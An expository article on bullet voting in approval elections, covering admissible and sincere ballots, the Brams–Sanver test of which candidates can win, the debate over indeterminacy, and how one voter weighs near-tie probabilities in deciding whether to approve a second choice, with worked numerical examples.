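# Bullet Voting in Approval Elections: When It Elects a Favourite and When It Backfires

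## How an approval ballot works and what a bullet vote changes

Approval voting elects one winner from several candidates. Each voter may vote for as many candidates as they wish, without ranking them. Every vote counts the same, and the candidate with the most votes wins. In *Approval Voting*, Robert Weber describes proposing the method in the early 1970s as a graduate student at Cornell. Brams and Fishburn worked out much of its theory in a 1978 article, also titled *Approval Voting*. Several learned societies, including the Mathematical Association of America and the American Statistical Association, have elected their officers this way.

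A bullet vote in an approval election is a ballot that approves only one candidate. In a ranked election, the term means a ballot that ranks only one candidate. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) distinguishes bullet votes from other truncated ballots, such as one that ranks two of four candidates.

Weber's proposal was a response to vote-splitting. In a plurality election each voter names one candidate, so two candidates with similar views can divide a majority between them and lose to a third. In 1970 the Conservative James Buckley won a New York seat in the US Senate with 39 percent of the vote, against 37 percent for Richard Ottinger and 24 percent for Charles Goodell, both more liberal. Brams and Fishburn thought that a majority almost surely preferred either of the two to Buckley. They also reported William Stratmann's estimate that in an approval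 election about 59 percent of voters would have approved of Goodell, and about 55 percent each of Ottinger and Buckley. Goodell finished last in the actual election but comes first in the estimate because supporters of both rivals would have approved of him too.

An Ottinger supporter could have mixed feelings about that estimate, because approving Goodell as well as Ottinger helps keep Buckley out but also helps Goodell beat Ottinger. Voting for Ottinger alone avoids helping Goodell, at some risk of letting Buckley win. From here on, A is the favourite whose supporters face this choice (Ottinger in the New York race), B is the broadly approved rival (Goodell), and C is the candidate whom supporters of A and B like least (Buckley).

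### What a second approval does to the count

Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C, and has already decided to approve A. Also approving B adds one vote to B's total and leaves A's unchanged. It can still make A lose the election, because A has to finish ahead of B to win.

The effect is easiest to see in the margins between pairs of candidates.

| Ballot | Change in A's margin over B | Change in A's margin over C | Change in B's margin over C |
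|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | +1 | +1 |

A bullet vote for A and a ballot approving both A and B help A equally against C. The bullet vote also helps A against B but doesn't change the margin between B and C, whereas approving both leaves A and B level and helps B against C. Weber points out that, with three candidates, approving two has the same effect on the relative totals as casting one negative vote against the third.

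Which ballot is better depends on who is close to winning. In *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?* (2026), the blogger eigentaylor considers a voter who prefers A to B and B to C, and gives two tallies of everyone else's votes. In the first, A and B have 100 each and C has 10. A bullet vote for A elects A, while approving both A and B leaves them tied. In the second, A has 10 and B and C have 100 each. A bullet vote for A leaves B and C in a tie that C might win, while approving both A and B elects B.

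FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked ballots, has made this its main objection to approval voting. In 2011 it argued that governmental elections should use only rules under which supporting a second choice cannot defeat the first, a requirement called "later-no-harm". It said that plurality voting, runoffs and instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers that candidate's ballots) meet this requirement. FairVote is right that approving a second choice can defeat the first. But plurality meets the requirement only because voters cannot record a second choice, so it does not help an Ottinger supporter who also wants to stop Buckley.

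### Which ballots are worth casting

With three candidates, a voter can fill in an approval ballot in eight ways, including approving nobody and approving everybody. Brams and Fishburn showed that a voter who ranks the three without ties needs to consider only two of these eight ballots.

Their argument rests on dominance. Hold the votes of everyone else fixed and compare the results of two ballots, then repeat this for every way the others might vote. One ballot dominates another, for a given voter, if its result is always at least as good and is strictly better in at least one case. A ballot is admissible if no other permitted ballot dominates it. For approval elections the theorem is short: a ballot is admissible exactly when it includes every candidate the voter likes best and none of those the voter likes least. (The theorem sets aside voters who are indifferent among all the candidates.)

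Laslier and Sanver (2010) give a brief proof in *The Basic Approval Voting Game* that a voter should always approve their favourite, A. Adding A to a ballot that omits it raises A's total by one and changes no other total. Either the result stays the same, or A joins a tie for first place, or A was already tied for first and now wins alone. None of these outcomes is worse for the voter, and in some elections the result is better. The same reasoning in reverse shows that a voter should never approve C, their least favourite.

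For the voter who ranks A, B, C, the first half of the rule removes the four ballots without A: the blank one, B alone, C alone, and B with C. The second half removes A with C and the ballot approving all three. A alone and A with B remain.

Under plurality, by contrast, a vote for B alone can be this voter's best ballot when A has no chance and B is in a close race with C, because the rules do not allow the voter to add A. In an approval election, the voter can approve both A and B with no disadvantage, so the only bullet vote worth considering is one for the favourite.

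The theorem depends on two assumptions about ties. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that a voter who prefers A to B would rather see A win outright than tie with B, and would rather see a tie than an outright win for B. The second extends this to larger ties, but Brams and Fishburn note that it can fail when the first ballot only decides who advances to a runoff. Merrill and Nagel (1987) studied such multistage procedures and found that some of their features encourage departures from purely sincere voting. The two-ballot result is therefore safest to apply to elections settled in one round.

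A ballot is sincere if it has no gaps, meaning that a voter who approves a candidate also approves every candidate they like better. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, describe such a ballot as having no "holes". For a voter who prefers A to B and B to C, approving A alone is sincere, and so is approving A and B. A voter who strictly ranks K candidates has K − 1 ballots that are both sincere and admissible: the top choice, the top two, and so on down to everyone but the last. With four or more candidates, a ballot with a gap can occasionally be the best one, but Endriss, in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, shows that in a three-candidate race even a voter who knows every other ballot gains nothing by voting insincerely.

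A supporter of A who drops B therefore misreports no preference. The ballot correctly shows that the voter prefers A to both B and C. It omits the voter's preference for B over C, just as approving both A and B would omit the preference for A over B.

### Voters who see only good and bad candidates

Some voters have no such decision to make. If a voter sorts the candidates into good and bad and is indifferent within each group, every good candidate is a favourite and every bad one a last choice. The admissibility rule then leaves only one ballot, which approves all the good candidates and nobody else, and no poll could give the voter a reason to change it. Brams and Fishburn call such preferences dichotomous and prove that only voters with these preferences have a single admissible ballot.

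A voter who likes A and B equally and dislikes C does best to approve both A and B, so a bullet vote would be a mistake. A voter who likes A and finds B and C equally bad does best to approve only A, which is a bullet vote but involves no strategy.

If the whole electorate is like this, approval voting also elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. For any two candidates X and Y, a voter who likes them equally adds a vote to both totals or to neither, and a voter who prefers X adds one to X only. X therefore finishes ahead of Y exactly when more voters prefer X to Y than the reverse. Brams and Fishburn prove that among methods with one ballot and no ranking, only approval voting always elects a Condorcet winner in such an electorate when one exists.

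eigentaylor argues that many real voters fit this description, or nearly do: people who will accept anyone from their own party, single-issue voters, and tired voters facing a long ballot who want only to avoid the candidates they dislike. This is plausible for a crowded field, but the argument has no measurement behind it. It also doesn't cover the voters who matter most here, those who prefer A to B, even slightly, and B to C. They have three levels of preference and two admissible ballots.

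### Opinion or strategy

Both ballots are sincere, so calling a bullet vote sincere does not show whether the voter cast it from conviction or to help a favourite win. That depends on how the voter would have voted without considering the other voters.

One answer uses Weber's stricter sense of "sincere", which describes a voter who has no information about how others will vote and so treats every close race as equally likely. Such a voter does best by approving every candidate they value above the average of the field. If the voter values A at 10 and C at 0, B is above the average when B is worth more than 5, halfway between the two. A voter who values B at 3 therefore approves only A, and one who values B at 8 approves both. If the second voter drops B after reading a poll that shows A and B nearly tied, that is a strategic bullet vote, though the ballot is identical to the first voter's.

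Brams and Sanver instead assume that voters approve the candidates they find acceptable. Some voters find only their first choice acceptable, while others accept everyone except their last choice. An approval ballot can record this difference, which a ranking cannot show. On their account, two people who both rank the candidates A, B, C may honestly vote differently, and the same rankings can produce different winners depending on which candidates voters find acceptable. They consider this an advantage of approval voting.

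The political scientist Richard Niemi complained in 1984, in words Endriss quotes, that having several sincere ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically". Since the rules don't single out one sincere ballot, an honest voter may as well choose the one that works best. Laslier and Sanver describe a large game-theory literature that goes further and treats approving a candidate as a strategic act with no meaning of its own. On that view, there is no distinction between opinion and strategy.

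A bullet vote counts here as strategic when the voter would otherwise have approved someone else too. This definition is useful because we can't judge what a campaign gains by urging its supporters to bullet vote without some idea of how they would have voted otherwise. Merrill and Nagel concluded that most strategic approval voting involves shortening the list of approved candidates. With three candidates ranked strictly A, B, C, a voter who would otherwise approve A and B can shorten the list only by dropping B.

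### An electorate of 100 voters

An invented electorate makes the choice concrete. The ballots in the table are opinions, cast before any campaign asks anybody to change them.

| Ranking | Voters | Ballots cast | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33 | 24 approve A and B; 9 approve A only | 33 | 24 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 27 | 15 approve B and A; 12 approve B only | 15 | 27 | 0 |
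| C, B, A | 40 | 8 approve C and B; 32 approve C only | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **48** | **59** | **40** |

B wins with 59 votes, 11 more than A. B has the smallest camp (the voters who rank a given candidate first) but also gets approvals from the other two camps, as did the winner in Stratmann's estimate for New York. In a plurality election where everyone voted for their favourite, C would have won with 40 votes to A's 33 and B's 27.

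B is also the Condorcet winner. In two-way contests, B would beat A by 67 voters to 33 with the support of B's and C's camps, and would beat C by 60 to 40 with the support of A's and B's camps. A would also beat C by 60 to 40, so a majority prefers either of the other candidates to C.

More than half the voters, 53 of them, cast bullet votes, and none of these votes is strategic. The 9 bullet voters in A's camp do not think B is good enough to approve. B leads A by 11 votes, 59 to 48, and 24 of B's votes come from voters who approve both and prefer A. These 24 have to decide whether to drop B. Each one who does lowers B's total by one and leaves A's unchanged.

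## Checking whether sincere ballots can elect the favourite at all

Before the 24 voters in A's camp decide whether to drop B from their ballots, they could check whether A can win. If no set of sincere ballots would elect A, a bullet vote for A only helps C against B.

Brams and Sanver devised a test that needs only the voters' rankings. For a given candidate, the analyst tallies the sincere ballots that would help that candidate most. A candidate who loses even on those ballots cannot win on any other sincere ballots.

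### Building the critical profile

A profile is a list of ballots, one for each voter. In a candidate's critical profile, voters who rank that candidate last approve only their own top choice. All other voters approve only that candidate and everyone they like better.

The test assumes that every voter ranks the candidates without ties and casts a ballot that is sincere (it skips no one ranked above an approved candidate) and admissible (it includes the favourite and leaves out the last choice).

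In the electorate of 100 voters, the three critical profiles are as follows.

| Camp | Voters | Ballots best for A | Ballots best for B | Ballots best for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33 | A | A and B | A |
| B, A, C | 27 | B and A | B | B |
| C, B, A | 40 | C | C and B | C |
| **Votes for A** | | **60** | 33 | 33 |
| **Votes for B** | | 27 | **100** | 27 |
| **Votes for C** | | 40 | 40 | **40** |

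All three candidates can win with sincere ballots. B is the easiest case because nobody ranks B last, so all 100 voters could sincerely approve B. C can win even though 60 voters rank C last. C does best when every voter casts a bullet vote, which reproduces the plurality result.

### Why no other sincere ballots do better

For any candidate i and rival j, a ballot raises i's margin over j by one if it approves i but not j, lowers it by one if it approves j but not i, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The proof considers voters case by case, according to how they rank i and j.

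- **Voters who prefer i to j.** No ballot can add more than one to i's margin. The critical ballot approves i and nobody below i, so it leaves out j and adds one.
- **Voters who prefer j to i but do not rank i last.** A sincere ballot that approves i must approve j as well, so these voters can never add to i's margin. The critical ballot approves both and leaves the margin unchanged, which is the best i can hope for.
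- **Voters who rank i last.** No admissible ballot of theirs includes i. If j is their favourite, every admissible ballot includes j, and i's margin falls by one whatever they do. If j is not their favourite, a bullet vote for the favourite leaves out j, and the margin stays where it was.

So each voter's critical ballot is at least as good for i, against every rival at once, as any other sincere ballot that voter could cast. When the ballots are added up, the critical profile therefore gives i the largest margin over each rival that any sincere profile can give.

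The proof also gives a quicker way to check whether i can win. On the critical ballots, i gains one vote over j for each voter who prefers i to j and loses one for each voter who ranks j first and i last. Other voters don't affect the margin. **Candidate i is therefore unable to win if and only if, for some rival j, more voters rank j first and i last than prefer i to j.** If the two numbers are equal, i can at best tie with j.

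In the running electorate, 60 voters prefer A to C and 40 rank C first and A last, so A's margin against C is 20. A's margin against B is 33, because 33 voters prefer A to B and nobody ranks B first and A last. The table lists both margins.

C passes more narrowly. Forty voters prefer C to A, and 33 rank A first and C last. If eight members of B's camp ranked A first instead and still ranked C last, A's camp would have 41 members and C could no longer win.

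A Condorcet winner i always passes this check. More than half the voters prefer i to any other candidate j, so fewer than half can rank j first and i last.

If B's 27 supporters instead ranked C second and A last, no set of sincere ballots could elect A. Only 33 voters would prefer A to C, while 40 would rank C first and A last. A campaign for bullet votes would then be futile even if every supporter of A complied.

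Laslier and Sanver remark that all candidates pass the test except in degenerate situations. That seems too strong for a three-way race, because there is nothing odd about a candidate with a third of the first choices whom everyone else ranks last. The remark is more plausible in a larger field, where first choices tend to scatter, so fewer voters rank any particular rival first.

### An example with seven voters

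Brams and Sanver illustrate the test with seven voters and four candidates, written in lower case to distinguish them from A, B and C. Three voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d; two rank them b, c, a, d; and two rank them d, b, c, a.

| Critical profile of | Three voters (a, b, c, d) | Two voters (b, c, a, d) | Two voters (d, b, c, a) | Votes for a, b, c, d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | b, c, a | d | 5, 2, 2, 2 | a wins |
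| b | a, b | b | d, b | 3, 7, 0, 2 | b wins |
| c | a, b, c | b, c | d, b, c | 3, 7, 7, 2 | b and c tie |
| d | a | b | d | 3, 2, 0, 2 | a wins |

Candidate d loses to a by three votes to two even on the sincere ballots that favour d most, so no sincere ballots can elect d. The shortcut gives the same answer, because three voters rank a first and d last, and only two prefer d to a.

Candidate c can tie for first place but can never win alone. All seven voters prefer b to c, so every sincere ballot that approves c also approves b.

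The example also shows why Brams and Sanver had to exclude the ballot that approves everyone. Such a ballot has no gaps, but it adds one vote to every candidate's total, so it has the same effect as abstaining. If all five voters who rank d last cast this ballot and the other two voted for d alone, d would win with seven votes, and each of the other candidates would have five.

### An outer limit

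Passing the test is weak evidence that a candidate could win easily, because the test allows every voter's ballot to change. Turning the original ballots into A's critical profile would require 44 of the 100 voters to change their votes. The 24 members of A's camp who approve B would drop B, the 12 members of B's camp who approve only B would add A, and the 8 members of C's camp who approve B would drop B.

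A's campaign can influence the 24 at most. It has no obvious way to persuade B's supporters to approve their favourite's closest rival, or C's supporters to vote for C alone. A's 33-vote lead over B in the critical profile is therefore an upper limit, and one campaign can achieve less than that. The test is most useful when a candidate fails it, because if the best possible ballots can't elect the candidate, more limited changes to the ballots can't either.

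The test also does not assign probabilities to the outcomes. Barrot, Gourvès and colleagues added them in *Possible Winners in Approval Voting* (2013) by assuming a probability distribution over the number of candidates each voter approves, from which they derived a distribution over the possible winners. They also found that it is easy to work out who can win alone, but computationally hard to decide whether a given group of two or more candidates can tie for first place.

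In the simplest version of this calculation, each voter in the running example tosses a fair coin to decide whether to approve one candidate or two. B would get 63.5 votes on average and A 46.5, while C would always get exactly 40 because nobody ranks C second. Although all three candidates pass the test, B would win outright more than 99.9 percent of the time.

### Indeterminacy or responsiveness

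Theorists have argued since the 1980s about whether such a wide range of possible winners counts against approval voting. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, argued that the method's most attractive properties depend on voters seeing candidates only as good or bad, an assumption he called "contrived and empirically unlikely". He objected that all other voters have more than one sincere ballot.

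Niemi also objected that the usual definition of sincerity "includes nothing about approval as such", so it counts a voter as sincere even if they leave out a candidate they find acceptable. *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) quotes the passage.

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) examined the range of outcomes in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*. Their opening example has fifteen voters and three candidates, X, Y and Z. Six voters rank them X, Z, Y, five rank them Y, Z, X, and four rank them Z, Y, X. Z is the Condorcet winner, and X would lose a two-way contest to either of the others by nine votes to six.

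Nobody ranks X second, so X always gets six votes. Y gets between five and nine, depending on how many of Z's four supporters also approve Y. Z gets between four and fifteen. Any of the three can win, and X does so if nearly everyone casts a bullet vote.

Saari and Van Newenhizen say that every order of finish is possible in this example. That is not quite right with exactly fifteen voters, because Z would need more than five votes and fewer than six to finish behind X and ahead of Y. Doubling the size of each group fixes the problem, and their general theorem is unaffected.

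A voting method is completely indeterminate if, for some set of voters' rankings, every order of finish is possible depending on how voters choose to have their ballots counted. The theorem is that, with three or more candidates, every method that offers more than one way to tally the same ranking is completely indeterminate. Such methods include approval voting and, when it accepts incomplete rankings, the Borda count, which awards points according to rank.

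They also prove that this can happen even when there is a Condorcet winner whom plurality voting would elect. It can still happen after small changes in the share of voters holding each ranking, so it doesn't depend on highly unusual examples. They conclude that a voter doesn't need to misstate a ranking to manipulate the result, because "the system itself provides the manipulative tools".

An earlier version of the work, *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting* (1985), called the outcomes "stochastic". (It used "bullet voting" for a different electoral rule, which gives each voter two votes and allows both to go to one candidate.) The later term is better because the count is not random. The theorem establishes that the rankings alone do not settle the result, although the ballots do.

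Brams, Fishburn and Merrill replied in *The responsiveness of approval voting* (1988) that this was a virtue, because the number of candidates voters approve can reflect how strongly they feel. On this view, the winner should depend on whether A's supporters think B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C.

An example that Brams and Sanver take from the economist Hervé Moulin gives this reply some support. Of 17 voters, six rank the candidates a > b > c, four b > a > c, four b > c > a, and three c > a > b. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, but b wins by eight votes to six if everyone must vote for one candidate, and by 14 to 13 if everyone must vote for two. Candidate a can win only when some voters approve one candidate and others approve two.

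Brams and Sanver also prove that any candidate who would win under plurality, the Borda count or instant runoff can win an approval election with sincere ballots. Under instant runoff, if i fails the test against j, more voters rank j first than prefer i to j. So i trails j as long as both remain in the race, and is eliminated before j.

Familiar voting methods produce different winners from the running electorate's rankings. Plurality elects C. Instant runoff eliminates B, transfers 27 ballots to A and elects A by 60 to 40. The Borda count elects B. Much of the indeterminacy under approval voting therefore comes from disagreement about what the rankings imply, which exists before anyone fills in an approval ballot. The other methods determine a winner from the rankings alone, while the approval result also depends on how many candidates each voter approves.

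Saari and Van Newenhizen found that many electorates allow every order of finish, but an order can be possible in an electorate without being likely. In their fifteen-voter example, X wins outright only if every voter approves a single candidate, or if just one voter approves a second and that voter isn't one of Z's four supporters. Each voter has two admissible ballots, so there are 32,768 combinations, and X wins outright in 12 of them.

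Simulations and real elections also suggest that the results are less erratic than the theorem allows. Lehtinen (2008) simulated elections and measured how often the winner had the highest total utility across all voters. Approval voting did well under every assumption about voters' behaviour he tried, and better than plurality. *Approval compatible voting rules* (Terzopoulou, Lang and Zwicker, 2025) describes work by Regenwetter and Grofman, based on an election of the Mathematical Association of America, in which approval totals and Borda scores tended to rank the candidates in the same order.

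The approval winner can differ from both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, as happened in the first contested presidential election of the Social Choice and Welfare Society. Brams and Fishburn, who examined that election in *A nail-biting election*, considered the race a toss-up.

None of this fully answers Niemi. When voters choose by independent coin tosses, their choices mostly cancel out, so extreme results are rare. A campaign for bullet votes pushes many ballots in the same direction at once, so calculations that assume coin tosses understate how far it could move the result.

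The case for responsiveness also assumes that the number of candidates a voter approves reflects the voter's opinion of them. If the 24 voters drop B because they have come to dislike B, a change of winner is the kind of response that Brams, Fishburn and Merrill defend. But if they do so because a campaign asked them to, their ballots no longer reflect their opinions of the candidates. Niemi's objection is strongest in this second case, though an incentive to vote strategically does not by itself show that the wrong candidate wins.

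Laslier's *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (2006) notes that the original exchange between Niemi and the method's defenders was limited by how few results existed on how strategic voters respond to one another. Laslier's own result favours approval voting. In a large electorate with good information about the candidates' standing, strategic voters elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. The Condorcet winner in the running example is B, so although A can pass the test, A's supporters have no assurance that dropping B will work.

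## How one voter weighs approving a second choice

Each of the 24 voters in A's camp who approve B controls one ballot, which almost never changes the result. Dropping B can matter only in a pivotal event, a tie or near-tie for first place that one ballot can tip. The voter therefore has to judge which near-ties are likely and how much is at stake in each.

### What a vote for B does in each near-tie

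Suppose one of the 24 voters values a win for A at 10, a win for B at 6 and a win for C at 0. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between these values matter. The table gives six possible counts of everyone else's votes and the value of the result under each of the voter's two possible ballots. A coin toss settles a tie, so a tie between A and B is worth 8.

| Others' votes for A, B, C | Result if the voter approves A alone | Result if the voter approves A and B | Effect of approving B |
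|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 40 | A wins (10) | A and B tie (8) | −2 |
| 49, 50, 40 | A and B tie (8) | B wins (6) | −2 |
| 30, 45, 45 | B and C tie (3) | B wins (6) | +3 |
| 30, 44, 45 | C wins (0) | B and C tie (3) | +3 |
| 45, 30, 45 | A wins (10) | A wins (10) | 0 |
| 44, 30, 45 | A and C tie (5) | A and C tie (5) | 0 |

In the first two rows, approving B is a mistake because it turns a win for A into a tie or a tie into a win for B. The voter loses 2, half the gap between A and B. In the next two rows, withholding approval from B is a mistake, and the voter loses 3, half the gap between B and C. In the last two rows, the ballots do equally well because both include A and a vote for B doesn't change the totals of A or C. The chance of an A–C tie therefore doesn't affect the decision.

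Write p(AB) for the chance of a near-tie for first place between A and B, p(BC) for the same chance between B and C, and uA, uB and uC for the values of the three possible winners. The voter should approve B when

**p(BC) × (uB − uC) > p(AB) × (uA − uB).**

The left side is the expected gain from helping B against C, and the right side is the expected loss from helping B against A. The factors of one half on the two sides cancel. Both chances are tiny in a large electorate, but only their ratio affects the comparison.

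Rearranging shows that a bullet vote is the better choice only if an A–B near-tie is more than (uB − uC) / (uA − uB) times as likely as a B–C near-tie. For the voter in the table, this threshold is 6/4, or 1.5. It rises steeply as uB approaches uA.

| Value of B (A = 10, C = 0) | A bullet vote pays if an A–B near-tie is more than this many times as likely as a B–C near-tie |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
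| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 |

Two supporters of A can therefore read the same poll, agree about what it means, and correctly cast different ballots. In the running example, B has 59 votes, A has 48 and C has 40, so a near-tie between A and B seems more likely than one between B and C. How much more likely depends on how far the final count could differ from those totals, which voters have to estimate from polls. It also depends on how other voters respond to the same information. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) study cases where voters act on their beliefs about near-ties and the resulting election confirms those beliefs.

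The inequality leaves out three-way ties. Durand, Macé and Núñez include them in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games* (2019) and obtain an exact version. These ties matter in two cases. If B and C are level and A is one vote behind, a bullet vote produces a three-way tie, worth 5.33 to the voter above, while approving both A and B elects B, worth 6. If A and B are each one vote behind C, a bullet vote produces an A–C tie, worth 5, while approving both produces a three-way tie, worth 5.33. In both cases, approving B is better for this voter and anyone else who values B above the midpoint between A and C, while a bullet vote is better for anyone who values B below it.

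Durand and colleagues show that a voter who prefers A to B and B to C should approve B if B's value to them exceeds a cutoff between C's and A's, which depends on how others are likely to vote. Without three-way ties, and with C valued at 0 and A at 1, the cutoff is p(AB) / (p(AB) + p(BC)), where p(AB) is the probability of a near-tie between A and B, and p(BC) the probability of one between B and C. If the only near-tie worth considering is between A and B, the cutoff rises to 1 and all these voters should bullet vote for A. If the only one is between B and C, it falls to 0 and they should all approve both A and B.

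Earlier models usually treated three-way ties as negligible. That assumption fails in every stable equilibrium of Durand and colleagues' model, where the number of voters is random. The simple inequality is therefore an approximation, and it is least reliable when all three candidates are close together.

### Weber's ratings

Weber reaches the same decision by rating each candidate, a method that also works for more than three candidates. To rate a candidate, the voter subtracts each rival's value from the candidate's, multiplies the difference by the chance of a near-tie between the two, and adds up the results. The voter approves every candidate with a positive rating. Weber defines each chance as the probability that a near-tie, if one occurs, is between those two candidates.

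In his example, a voter values candidates A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, and puts the chances at 0.7 for A–B, 0.2 for A–C and 0.1 for B–C.

| Candidate | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × (10 − 5) + 0.2 × (10 − 0) | +5.5 |
| B | 0.7 × (5 − 10) + 0.1 × (5 − 0) | −3.0 |
| C | 0.2 × (0 − 10) + 0.1 × (0 − 5) | −2.5 |

Only A has a positive rating, so the voter should cast a bullet vote. B's rating is the left side of the earlier inequality minus the right. An A–B near-tie is seven times as likely as a B–C one, so the voter would have to value B above 8.75 to approve it. The voter who values B at 6 should bullet vote here too, because approving B has an expected loss of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and an expected gain of only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Withholding approval is the worse mistake if the race is between B and C, but the voter thinks that race is much less likely.

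B is rated below C, even though the voter likes C least. Weber chose the numbers to show what follows under the Borda count, where a voter must give two points to one candidate, one to another and none to the third. This voter would do best to give the single point to C, because a point for B is more likely to hurt A. In an approval election the voter can withhold approval from both B and C, and so is no longer tempted to support C.

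### Voting without information

The above-average rule for voters with no information also follows from the ratings. If every near-tie is equally likely, a candidate's rating depends only on the sum of the differences between that candidate's value and each other candidate's. This sum is positive exactly when the candidate is worth more than the average of the field. With three candidates, the rule amounts to a break-even ratio of 1.

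Under the rule of approving every candidate worth more than the average, adding a bad candidate can lead a voter to approve more of the others. Suppose a voter values A at 10, B at 3 and C at 0, and so approves only A. If a fourth candidate worth −20 enters, the average falls from 4.33 to −1.75, and the voter should now approve A, B and C. This is sensible if the newcomer is as likely as anyone to be in a close race, but a newcomer with no support is a poor reason to vote for C. In that case, even rough knowledge of who is viable would be a better guide than the plain average.

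Weber also calculated how well the rule would serve a large electorate if everyone followed it. He assumed that each voter's value for each candidate is independent and uniformly distributed, and he measured how much of the possible improvement over a randomly chosen winner each voting method achieves. With three candidates, approval voting achieves 87.5 percent, the Borda count 86.6 percent and plurality 75 percent. Approval voting's lead over Borda is slight, and the assumption of independence leaves out the parties and factions that make bullet voting tempting.

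### When the best ballot has a gap

A gapped ballot can help the voter only when there are at least four candidates. In Weber's example, there is a 0.5 chance of a near-tie between the voter's first and second choices, a 0.5 chance of one between the third and fourth, and no chance of any other. A vote for the second choice can then only hurt the first, and a vote for the third can only hurt the fourth, so the best ballot approves the first and third choices and skips the second, whatever exact values the voter places on the candidates.

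Weber gives a condition that rules this out. The ratio between any two candidates' chances of being in a near-tie with another candidate must be the same whoever that other candidate is. If the second choice is twice as likely as the third choice to be in a near-tie with the first, it must also be twice as likely to be in one with the fourth. The example breaks this condition as badly as possible, since the second choice can tie only with the first and the third choice can tie only with the fourth.

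One way to satisfy the condition is to give each candidate a single "strength" and make the chance of each near-tie proportional to the product of the two candidates' strengths. A candidate's rating is then positive exactly when the voter values that candidate above the strength-weighted average of the field. The voter therefore never skips a candidate while approving another ranked lower. Weber calls the condition "not-unreasonable", which seems fair for an ordinary race in which some candidates are more popular than others. It is less convincing when the contest could develop in one of two quite different ways.

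De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2005), in *Approval Voting: Three Examples*, describe an election with three voters and four candidates in which the first voter's only best reply is a gapped ballot, approving her first and third choices but not her second. She values the candidates at 1000, 867, 866 and 0. The second voter always approves her second choice, and three times in four also approves her first. The third voter always approves her fourth choice, and three times in four also approves her third. The gapped ballot gives her an expected value of 917.4, compared with 917.0 for her best sincere ballot, a bullet vote.

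The other two voters are also choosing their best replies, so nobody has a reason to change, and this stays true if the values change slightly. Careful voters can therefore have good reason to cast gapped ballots. But the advantage here is less than half a point on a scale of a thousand, in an example built to produce it.

Nuñez (2010), in *Sincere Scoring Rules*, studies methods in which voters award points from fixed lists, again with a random number of voters. He finds that approval voting is the only such method that always leads strategic voters to sincere ballots when there are three candidates. As before, voters may cast insincere ballots when there are four or more. *The strategic sincerity of Approval voting* (Nuñez, 2014) separates two reasons for skipping a preferred candidate. The first arises when that candidate gets no votes, and suitable assumptions about how strongly voters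 feel rule it out. The second depends only on the voter's ranking and can arise even when the candidate has some support.

### When a sincere ballot is always among the best

All the gapped ballots above come from uncertainty about how others will vote. But Endriss proves in *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a voter who knows exactly how everyone else will vote always has a sincere ballot that does at least as well as any other.

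Endriss's proof sorts candidates by their totals before the last voter votes. Some are in the lead, some are exactly one vote behind, and the rest cannot win. If the voter approves any of the leaders, they can do at least as well by approving their favourite leader and everyone they like better. That leader then wins outright, and the ballot has no gap. The case is harder when the voter approves only candidates one vote behind, who then tie with all the leaders. Endriss shows how to close the gaps in such a ballot one at a time without making the outcome worse.

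The voter still needs a way to compare one tie with another. Suppose the other voters have given the four candidates 9, 10, 9 and 10 votes, listed from this voter's favourite to least favourite. Three outcomes are worth considering.

- Approving only the first choice creates a tie between the first, second and fourth.
- Approving the first and second elects the second.
- Approving the first and third creates a four-way tie.

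The gapped ballot is best only if the voter prefers the four-way tie to both of the other outcomes. This is impossible if a random draw breaks ties and the voter cares about the average value of the result. A voter who prefers the four-way tie to the three-way tie must value the third choice above the average of the other three candidates. A voter who prefers the four-way tie to a win for the second choice must value the second choice below the average of the other three. Together, these conditions imply that the voter values the third choice more than the second, which contradicts the ranking.

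In the earlier paper by Endriss, a computer program checked all 65 relevant situations with four candidates, assuming only a few basic principles about how people compare ties. The 9, 10, 9, 10 pattern was the only one in which a gapped ballot could help the voter. There are 10 such exceptions with five candidates, 63 with six, 321 with seven and 1,447 with eight. None of these exceptions occur, for any number of candidates, if the voter maximises expected value and a fair random draw breaks ties.

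Endriss later proved the same guarantee for voters who judge a tie only by its best and worst candidates, voters who judge it by its middle candidate, and complete optimists and pessimists. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on voters calculating averages.

A voter who is unsure how others will vote may do best with an insincere ballot. Endriss gives the example of a single other voter who is equally likely to approve the first two of four candidates or the last two. If a voter values the four at 10, 8, 6 and 0, an insincere ballot that approves the first and third but skips the second yields 8 on average, because it elects the first choice in one case and the third in the other. The best sincere ballot, a vote for the first choice alone, yields 7.67. Each situation has a sincere best reply, but no sincere ballot is best in both.

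Under these theorems, Endriss says, voters can still choose strategically among sincere ballots and often benefit from doing so. For a supporter of A in a three-way race, the theorems rule out the ballots that were already unattractive but do not settle whether to approve B as well.

### Whether people vote this way

Few voters will work out a ratio of near-ties, and the experiment in *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* suggests that their choices often won't match the ones based on it. Participants' earnings depended on which candidates won, and some of the votes were missing when they chose. In each of two scenarios, nearly four in five approved their top few candidates without skipping any, which was the right kind of ballot, but they rarely approved the right number of candidates.

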